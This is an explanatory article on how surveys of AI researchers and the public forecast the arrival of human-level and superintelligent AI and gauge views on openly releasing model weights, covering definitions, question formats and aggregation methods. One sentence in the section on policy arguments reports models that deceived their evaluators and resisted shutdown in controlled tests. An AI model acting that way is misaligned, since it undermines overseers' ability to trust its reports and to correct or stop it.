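# Polling experts and the public on when superintelligent AI will arrive and whether frontier models should be openly released

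## What these polls ask and who runs them

Polling about advanced AI goes back to the early 1970s, when a few dozen computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. Academics, think tanks, forecasting groups and news organisations now poll AI researchers and the public regularly, and many of them add questions about what governments and companies ought to do. A short poll of the kind a reader might meet online puts one question of each sort:

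- Will superintelligent AI arrive within 5, 10 or 20 years?
- Do you favour open-source release of frontier models?

This poll is an invented example. Almost every choice in it affects what the answers can mean, including the time periods offered, the words "superintelligent" and "open-source", and who happens to see it. Later sections examine these choices.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard, met by AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. AGI might lead to ASI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the idea that a machine of roughly human ability could create a more intelligent one, which could create a better one still, until machines far exceeded human ability. Pollsters define both terms in different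 ways, and the dates respondents give vary with the definitions.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can let people use the model over the internet and cut off users who abuse it. Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. People often call this "open-sourcing", though software developers use that term more strictly.

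### Forecasts and stances

Answers to the superintelligence question are forecasts, which events can prove right or wrong, sometimes quickly. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, asked people to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 3.4 hours from experts and 3 hours from the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months of the year left.

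A stance is a view about what should be done, so events can't prove it wrong as they can a forecast. In September 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,118 US voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, about open-sourcing powerful AI models. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed it and 23% supported it. Events might undermine a belief behind one of those answers, for instance that criminals would make heavy use of open models, but the voter could still oppose open release for some other reason. The claim that 47% of voters hold this view can be false, since the sample may be skewed or respondents may have made up an answer on the spot.

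Someone who expects superintelligence within five years might oppose open release for fear of misuse, or favour it for fear that one company would end up with all the power. A person's answer to one question therefore may not predict their answer to the other. Some evidence from a related pair of questions suggests that people who expect very powerful AI don't necessarily want to restrict it. A University College London (UCL) team surveyed AI researchers and compared them with the British public. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, Tech Brew (2025) reported.

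Some forecasts are so closely related to a policy question that readers can mistake them for opinions on it. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. Of these, 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. An expert who predicts that the technology will spread may dread that outcome, so these percentages don't support either side on whether companies should publish weights.

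### Four kinds of poll

An expert survey puts its questions once to a group with relevant knowledge. The best-known example is run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in the autumn of 2023. All of them had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning roughly that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey a year earlier, the combined forecast reached 50% at 2060.

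Some expert surveys ask about concerns or policy positions rather than dates. The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers are useful as evidence of how researchers currently perceive risk, not as predictions. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

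A repeated expert panel surveys the same people each time, so a change in its forecast is unlikely to come from a change in who answered. That is harder to rule out with one-off surveys. Between 2022 and 2023 the AI Impacts forecast moved thirteen years, but the number of participants also roughly quadrupled and the number of venues they were recruited from rose from two to six. Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider pool had affected the forecast and found no notable effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted a small group of participants from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and found that their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant.

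The current example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The institute also questions members of the public for comparison. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only a panel could show such small changes with any confidence. A panel also builds a track record for each member. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About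 the Future of AI*, the institute says it looks forward to finding out who was most accurate on near-term questions and what those people believe about everything else.

A representative public poll is meant to describe a whole population, usually the adults or voters of one country, from a sample that resembles it. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published one on AI in October 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pollsters mostly ask the public for stances like these, which is reasonable because a citizen needs no technical knowledge to have a legitimate view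 of what the government should put first.

Informal polls, such as a show of hands at a conference or a vote on social media, have no sampling plan. Some are more careful than others. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anyone to fill in an online survey, and its organisers later compare the answers with events. It is still informal because the respondents choose themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 2025 participants as, roughly, junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, seventeen years earlier than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected it, although the two surveys defined the term differently.

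Yet the same volunteers' median forecast of how AI would score on benchmarks in 2025 was about right. They underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. A self-selected group can forecast well, but its answers represent only the views of the people who filled in the form, not those of AI researchers or any other wider group.

### The first polls that asked for dates

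The oldest known survey on the timing of human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the following year, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll. The survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence "at adult human level", and the published answers fall into five bands.

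Thirty-four years later the organisers of AI@50 tried something similar. This was a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 meeting that launched AI as a field. Participants voted live, with wireless devices, on dozens of multiple-choice questions over three days. One asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, a phrase that echoes the proposal for the original meeting. The organisers did not publish the results, and Müller and Bostrom later obtained them. For Michie's poll the counts come from Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. (Müller and Bostrom print percentages for it that add up to only 62, and that look very much like counts read off Michie's graph.)

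| Michie's poll, 1972 | Answers | AI@50, 2006 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | Within 10 years | 6 |
| 10 years | 1 | 11 to 25 years | 3 |
| 20 years | 16 | 26 to 50 years | 14 |
| 50 years | 20 | More than 50 years | 50 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | Never | 50 |
| Total | 63 | Total | 123 |

The median answer among Michie's respondents was fifty years, which does not fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was longer than almost every later survey had produced up to then, and that the poll contains far more predictions than the eleven others from before 1980 in a well-known collection. That collection consists of public statements, which tend to be more optimistic. The poll's coarse answer bands may exaggerate the respondents' caution a little, since someone who expected thirty-five years would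 probably have rounded up to fifty.

By the end of 1992, the seventeen people who chose ten or twenty years had turned out to be wrong. The twenty who chose fifty years, a period that ended in 2022, were either badly wrong or only a few years early, depending on how one reads "adult human level". The longest period the invented poll offers is twenty years, so 46 of the 63 respondents in 1972 would have had no period to choose.

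About four in five voters in the AI@50 poll said that fully simulating human intelligence would take more than fifty years or would never happen. This is weaker evidence than it appears. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two cautions from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness. Someone could think a conscious machine impossible and still expect machines to do every job. The number of votes also varied, from 123 on this question to 89 on one about understanding the brain the same day, so the results don't all come from quite the same group of people.

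AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists no surveys between Michie's poll and 2005, then eleven in under a decade. Most were tiny, with 21 people at one conference and 35 at another. The largest, an informal poll from 2007, drew 888 answers, but it is no longer clear who took part. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 drew 170 answers from four groups. It asked for the year by which there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed, and defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts later did. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040. AI Impacts began surveying on a larger scale in 2016.

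Questions about what people want from AI are as old as questions about when it will arrive. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) surveyed AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated when hypothetical AI products would exist as prototypes and when they would reach the market, and judged how desirable their applications would be.

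### Why people cite them in policy arguments

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows how it will develop, and there is no established method for predicting that. Grace and colleagues therefore argue for surveying AI researchers, whose guesses deserve some weight because they know the technology and have watched it progress. The same paper warns that these researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), adds that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their own subject.

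People often drop these cautions when they cite a number in an argument, and one survey can contain numbers that support opposite sides. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But when asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. A campaigner for urgent regulation could accurately quote the 2027 figure and an opponent the 2116 figure. Neither figure is enough to settle policy, which also depends on how much risk a society should accept and what it would give up to reduce it.

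Public polls carry the authority of voters rather than experts. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told policymakers and companies in 2023 to attend to the "decisive signals" in its results. "Decisive" is a strong word for the results on the open-source question, on which about 30% of voters took neither side. AIPI also says openly that it campaigns for guardrails on AI. This doesn't prove that its polls are slanted, but it is a good reason to read the questions before the percentages. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a dispute over regulation in which one side warns that early rules would forfeit economic gains and cede ground to China, while the other points to models that deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. The report presents its survey as a measure of where voters stand in the meantime.

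Some pollsters only want to find out whether the people who dominate the debate are typical. Tech Brew quotes the UCL team as complaining that the wide range of views among AI researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". LEAP's founders gave a similar reason for setting up their panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes clashing narratives about AI and little systematic work on what experts and the public believe. For that purpose, the spread of answers matters more than the median, and a headline figure such as "2047" doesn't show the spread.

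## Defining the AI whose arrival is to be dated

The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 come from the same AI Impacts survey. The two questions differed mainly in the milestone participants were asked to date.

### All tasks or all occupations

One question was about HLMI, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do accountancy would count even if no firm bought it.

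The word "unaided" excludes a machine that needs a person to check its work. "Every" makes the standard very strict, since a single task that machines do badly or expensively would delay the date. Neither wording specifies which human workers the machines have to outperform, so one participant could have pictured an average surgeon and another the best surgeon in the world.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. HLMI therefore can't arrive before FAOL, but the forecasts put HLMI first. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. This ten-year gap grows to 69 years at the 50% mark, where it was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

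The 2016 answers are odd in other ways. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers before any statistical processing. Participants put an even chance of HLMI 40 years away and an even chance of machines that could replace AI researchers 50 years away, although HLMI must itself be able to do AI research. Participants in the occupations group also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Their median was 100 years for that job and 90 years for all occupations together. The same group answered both questions, so some of them probably contradicted themselves.

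### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Different people gave the two dates. In 2023, AI Impacts decided at random who saw which question, and 1,714 participants gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The gap therefore doesn't require anyone to have contradicted themselves. But random assignment also makes the two groups alike apart from luck, and luck is a poor explanation for a difference this large, in groups this large, in three surveys running. The split may have kept participants from noticing the problem. Someone who had to give both dates might have changed one of them, and it would be useful to know which.

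The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts appears in the raw survey answers, but its size depends on the statistical method. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each participant's three answers and then averaged the curves, which put the two forecasts 69 years apart. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers from 2023. Participants who were asked for the number of years until an even chance gave medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, a gap of 50 years. Those who were asked for the chance within twenty years gave medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

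The two questions also came with different instructions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research. As a rough calculation, suppose the questions were otherwise identical and the chance of success within twenty years was 30% if science carried on. For the overall chance to fall to 2%, the chance of science carrying on could be no more than 2 in 30, or about 7%. The typical AI researcher would have to be at least 93% sure that something would badly disrupt science within two decades. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the median researcher is.

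The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL group reached the question about all occupations, they had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77). These participants had just thought about a hard case, while the HLMI group had only the abstract phrase "every task". The late date for AI researchers in 2016 fits this explanation, because there too people gave a longer forecast when they had a particular job to think about. However, the FAOL question came at the end of the sequence in both 2016 and 2023, so the data can't separate the effect of the sequence from that of the word "occupation". Asking a third group only the FAOL question would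 help to separate them.

The survey's preprint, which Grace and colleagues posted in January 2024, adds two suggestions based on their experience testing the questions. Participants may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also take FAOL to require that employers actually use the machines, despite the instruction about adoption. Both suggestions seem plausible, but there is no quantitative evidence for either yet.

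Grace and colleagues also derived a third estimate from the survey. They asked participants how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is better, because each participant judged a single area, and the date for machines that can do everything depends on the slowest area rather than the median one.

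Writers who quote either forecast tend to give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at twenty publications that cited the preprint and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI figure, and one gave both. To remedy this, Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions, which, with some other changes of method, puts the 50% date at 2073. Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but it gives a date for a question that AI Impacts never asked, and it hides that a change of wording moved the forecast by most of a century. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". Anyone quoting the survey would do better to give both dates and briefly explain what each refers to.

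### Superintelligence as a second step

Machines only slightly better and cheaper than people at every task would count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not as superintelligence. AI Impacts asks survey participants to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to estimate the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years of that point and within thirty years.

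This form of question goes back to Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which people associated with particular groups and opinions. It meant a machine that could carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", which could refer to most professions or to the professions in which most people work. Machines that could drive, serve in shops and do routine office work might be able to do the jobs of a large share of workers but not most professions.

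AI Impacts modelled its 2016 question on an earlier survey's but raised the standard to cover every task, partly because it worried that people had taken the old definition to mean a fairly low level of ability. The median answer to the most similar question was 2057, later than the 2035 to 2050 range of earlier surveys. The new wording may have caused some of the difference, but AI Impacts also surveyed a different group of people.

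The questions about superintelligence changed as well. The table gives the median chance that participants assigned to it after HLMI.

| Survey | What the machines must do | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Be vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
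| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same wording | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same wording | 10% | 60% |

The 75% figure depends a good deal on who answered. Of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom approached, 170 responded, and 72 of those had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. That group's median estimate for thirty years was 90%. The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 50%, as did AI Impacts' participants in 2016.

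The question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". An AI lawyer only slightly better than a human one would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. It would transform the legal profession, but few people would call it superintelligent. Some of the 60% may therefore reflect an expectation that computing will get cheaper.

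Asking in two steps lets someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist still say what would follow if it did. It also separates views about when HLMI will come from views about how fast things will move afterwards. But the second answer doesn't give a date for superintelligence. To get one, suppose that a single person held both of the group's views in 2023, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, whenever it came. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at least 30% that superintelligence exists by 2077. (The figure would be somewhat higher, because HLMI might arrive after 2047 and superintelligence follow quickly.) If the same person started from the FAOL date of 2116, the 30% would apply to 2146, so the uncertainty over tasks and occupations also affects the date for superintelligence.

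### A definition with numbers in it

For the April–May 2026 wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote a much more detailed definition, though of AGI and not superintelligence. The AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

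"Commercially available" rules out a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The 90th-percentile professional is better than about nine in ten of their colleagues, which gives forecasters a clearer standard than a "typical human". The definition also fixes the standard at 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise if AI helps professionals improve. The standard will be easier to apply to some jobs than others. A firm can rank its sales staff by sales, but there is no agreed way to identify the 90th-percentile judge or novelist.

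The institute limits the question to non-physical work, so forecasters don't have to guess whether robots matter, which AI Impacts' participants may have had to do. Someone will still need to decide whether nursing or teaching small children is mainly non-physical. Because of the 90% threshold, a single task that machines can't do can't delay AGI as it could delay HLMI, although a single occupation that is hard to automate can. The threshold doesn't specify whether to count tasks by number, hours or value, and clients might be paying mainly for the tenth that a machine can't do.

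The cost limit excludes a system that is very capable but too expensive to run. It is looser than the limit for HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human workers. A system that drafted better contracts than a good lawyer at three times the cost could count towards AGI but not towards HLMI. The limit also needs to specify a place, because wages vary so much between countries that a system affordable by San Francisco standards could be far too expensive by Manila's.

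The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI as defined existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert's answers, 80% and 2050, are therefore forecasts of the panel's majority opinion. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 but expects no majority to agree that it has until 2045 should answer 2045.

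Deciding by vote makes sense because nobody is going to test a system against professionals in every office job, so somebody will have to use judgement, and a vote at least produces a definite result. But panelists may go by a general impression of how capable AI has become instead of applying the definition, or they may disagree about borderline occupations. Few of today's panelists are likely to be voting in the 2090s, so a forecaster who expects a late date also has to guess who will be on the panel.

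Even in writing, the details of a definition can easily change. A footnote in the institute's own report describes AGI as a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This wording raises the human standard, replaces the 90% threshold with a vaguer one and drops the cost limit. A journalist who copied the footnote would be presenting the forecast as if it were about a different event.

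The Sentience Institute, a US research group, asked US adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would be created in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It did not define the terms because it wanted to learn what people expected based on their own understanding of them. That is a reasonable aim, and a long definition might have put many people off. The median respondent expected AGI sooner than human-level AI, though many specialists use the two terms for much the same thing. Without definitions, nobody can tell whether respondents saw a real difference between the two or were guessing at unfamiliar terms, and nobody will be able to judge which respondents were right.

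### Rewriting the invented poll's question

The invented poll asked, "Will superintelligent AI arrive within 5, 10 or 20 years?" Two people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer, because "superintelligent" has no threshold and "arrive" could mean that a laboratory has built the system, that customers can buy it or that it is in wide use. A version for a poll held in December 2026 might read:

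> Will one AI system, working without human help, beat teams of five leading professionals in at least 90 of the 100 desk jobs on our list by 31 December 2031? To win in a job, the system must produce better work than the team in at least nine of ten comparisons. The judges will be specialists who do not know which work came from the system.

The organisers would repeat the question for 2036 and 2046. Before anyone answered, they would publish the list of jobs, the pieces of work to be compared, and the name of the body that would run the comparisons and announce the result. They would also state that the question would be void if the comparisons never took place.

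Because the list is fixed, respondents don't have to imagine every task or occupation, and because it covers only "desk jobs", they don't have to consider robots. Beating a team of leading professionals is a rough stand-in for "far exceeds the best humans". It works better for engineering than for poetry, where a team of five may write no better than one person. The definition has no price criterion, so a system can't qualify merely by being cheap. The system doesn't have to be on sale, but its owner must submit it for testing.

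The new question is more precise, but it is several times as long as the old one and covers only a hundred jobs, while superintelligence is supposed to cover nearly all cognitive tasks. A full test would also mean paying five professionals for each of a thousand comparisons. Organisers who can't afford that could keep the same thresholds and let a named panel vote on whether a system has met them, as LEAP does. They would need to say in advance who sits on the panel, when it votes and what happens if the vote is tied.

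## Choosing between periods, years and probabilities

The rewritten question names a clear event and a date, but respondents can still answer only yes or no. Someone who puts the chance at 51% and someone who puts it at 99% would both answer yes, so the results wouldn't distinguish them. Other formats collect more information from each respondent, but their questions are usually harder to answer.

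| Format | Example | What an answer provides | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will it arrive within ten years? | Which side of some threshold the person is on | Very little |
| Choice of bands | Will it arrive within 10 years, in 11 to 25, in 26 to 50, later or never? | A rough best guess | Settling on one date |
| Fixed years | What is the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years? | Three probabilities | Putting numbers on uncertainty |
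| Fixed probabilities | In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | Three dates | The same, then working back to a date |
| Progress so far | How much of the way to human level has your field come in 20 years? | A rate of progress | Knowledge of a field, but no forecast |

### What "40% said yes" can mean

Suppose 40% of respondents say yes to "within ten years", and everyone says yes if they think the chance is above 50% and no otherwise. The group's average probability could then be anywhere from just over 20% to 70%. It is lowest if the yes voters are all barely above 50% and the no voters are all at zero (0.4 × 50% = 20%), and highest if the yes voters are all certain and the no voters are all at 50% (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%).

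The range of possible average probabilities is fifty points wide however the vote splits. If 30% say yes, for instance, it runs from 15% to 65%. Polling more people doesn't narrow it, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how likely each person thinks the event is. A newspaper that reported this result as "a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years" would be mistaking a share of people for a probability.

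In a real poll the range is wider still, because some people say yes to anything with a decent chance of happening and others only when they are nearly sure. Organisers can deal with this by asking whether arrival within ten years is "more likely than not". If they ask the same question about several periods, they can work out roughly when the median respondent thinks the chance of arrival reaches 50%. For example, if 40% say yes to ten years and 60% say yes to twenty, that point is between ten and twenty years from now.

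Asking people to choose a band of years may not give the same result, because they may interpret "when" differently. Suppose someone gives a 35% chance to the next 10 years, 25% to years 11 to 25, 20% to years 26 to 50 and 20% to anything later. They could honestly choose the first band because it is the most likely, or the second because that is where the cumulative chance reaches 50%. The invented poll's options, "within 5, 10 or 20 years", also overlap, so a respondent who expects superintelligence in three years could tick all three.

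### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The large surveys use the two formats that ask each person for three numbers. A fixed-years question in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asked for the percentage chance of full automation of labor in 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-probabilities version gives the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and asks for the years. Someone with a settled view should be able to answer either version, and both sets of answers should describe the same view.

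AI Impacts tested whether the question format affects forecasts. In its 2023 survey, it randomly assigned each participant to give either years or probabilities, and kept to that format throughout to avoid confusion. Grace and colleagues report that the group asked for years reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 17 years, while the group asked for probabilities reached it in 34 years. Asking for probabilities by fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

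The difference already appears in the raw answers. According to Adamczewski, the median participant who was asked for a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, while the median participant who was asked about fixed periods reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap is wider for retail salespeople. About 85% of participants asked for a year said there would be a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043 or earlier, but half of those asked about 2043 gave a chance of 50% or less.

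Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the format must have caused most of a difference this large. The experiment can't show which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues don't choose between them. Every result they display combines the two, so the well-known 2047 estimate blends one group's estimate of about 2040 with the other's of about 2057. They take the effect as a sign that even a group's combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. The shift toward earlier dates between surveys is less in doubt, because even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

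The gap has some plausible explanations, though the experiment did not test them. Asking "In how many years?" assumes that the event will happen. A sceptic can answer 0% to all three fixed-years questions, but one who is asked for a number of years must invent an enormous one or accept the assumption. Some respondents did give enormous numbers, so the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, against a median of 50. Mentioning 40 or 50 years in the question may also suggest that these are sensible timescales.

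Neither format seems too hard for AI researchers. Grace says in *FAQ* that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most frequently skipped question, about the number of years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90% response rate.

Percentages are less reliable for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of death by lightning. Grace doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results, since to her knowledge the effect has turned up only once, and a person who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right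 for medians, but a poll on superintelligence within five years will attract some answers of 1%, and the people who give them may mean one in ten thousand rather than one in a hundred.

The choice of format depends partly on the poll's purpose. A legislator deciding on a law that lapses in 2031 needs the probability that superintelligent AI will arrive by then, which a fixed-years question supplies directly. An organiser who wants to compare results with Müller and Bostrom's needs to fix the probabilities, as they did. Anyone who plans to repeat a fixed-years poll should decide whether to fix the period or the date, since "within ten years" refers to 2036 this year and 2037 next year.

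Where there is a measured scale, organisers can also fix the date and ask for a quantity. In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task AI would complete by the end of 2026. It also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superintelligence has no such scale, so the invented poll has to use dates and probabilities. The simplest fix is to replace "Will one AI system…" with "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that one AI system…", and to give a random half of respondents the fixed-probabilities version. Online survey software makes the split easy, and the organisers would learn how much their headline result depends on the format.

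### Asking how far a field has come

The economist Robin Hanson asks about past progress instead of the future. He asked AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the previous twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists fifteen estimates, added between 2012 and 2017, and twelve of them are 10% or lower. A field that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180 years at the same pace, and one that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

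Asking researchers about past progress is attractive because they know their field's past better than anyone knows its future. But they still have to decide what counts as human level, and Hanson's respondents seem to have used very different standards. Two of them said that constraint satisfaction, the branch of AI that handles problems like timetabling, had already passed human level. A third, who worked on "constraint reasoning", put its progress over twenty years at 10%.

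The projection is also a straight line, so it leaves out any change in the pace of progress. AI Impacts says in its summary that only one respondent had seen progress speed up, but the table beneath it now lists four who reported acceleration, two who reported a slowdown and three who saw roughly no change. In the much larger 2023 survey, 60% of researchers said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

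AI Impacts' 19-year projection from 2023 came from a similar question. The drop from Hanson's century may partly reflect real progress, since large language models arrived in between, and partly who happened to talk to Hanson. A question that can yield 19 years or several centuries is a poor way to get a date, but it is more useful for checking the dates people give. A researcher who says their field has come 5% of the way in twenty years but expects human-level AI by 2040 should be able to explain what will change.

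### From three answers to one curve

To turn the 2023 answers about HLMI, some of them probabilities and some of them years, into a single forecast, AI Impacts went through these steps:

1. Treat each person's three answers as points on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. A participant who gave 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50 supplies the points (5, 10%), (20, 50%) and (50, 90%).
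2. Draw a smooth rising curve as close as possible to the three points. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. The computer picks the numbers that minimise Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is a probability from the participant's answers and p̂ᵢ is the curve's value in the same year.
3. Take a calendar year, read off the probability from everybody's curve, and average them. Repeat for every year.
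4. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The second step makes the two formats comparable by producing a full curve for each participant, whether they gave probabilities or years. It also adds probabilities that participants never gave. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, and Adamczewski found that when the fit was difficult, the third point tended to have no effect on the curve. One participant thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. At least 15% of the fits were very poor. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed.

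The third step matters more, because "average" can mean the mean or the median. Here are the chances that three invented people each give to some event by four dates.

| | 2035 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Ben | 10% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Chloe | 0% | 5% | 20% | 36% |
| Mean | 25% | 45% | 66% | 75% |
| Median | 10% | 40% | 80% | 90% |

The mean starts above the median because Ana's forecast raises it, and ends below the median because Chloe's lowers it. Both reach 50% in the mid-2050s, but the median reaches 80% by 2075, while the mean is still below 80% in 2100. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations in the survey.

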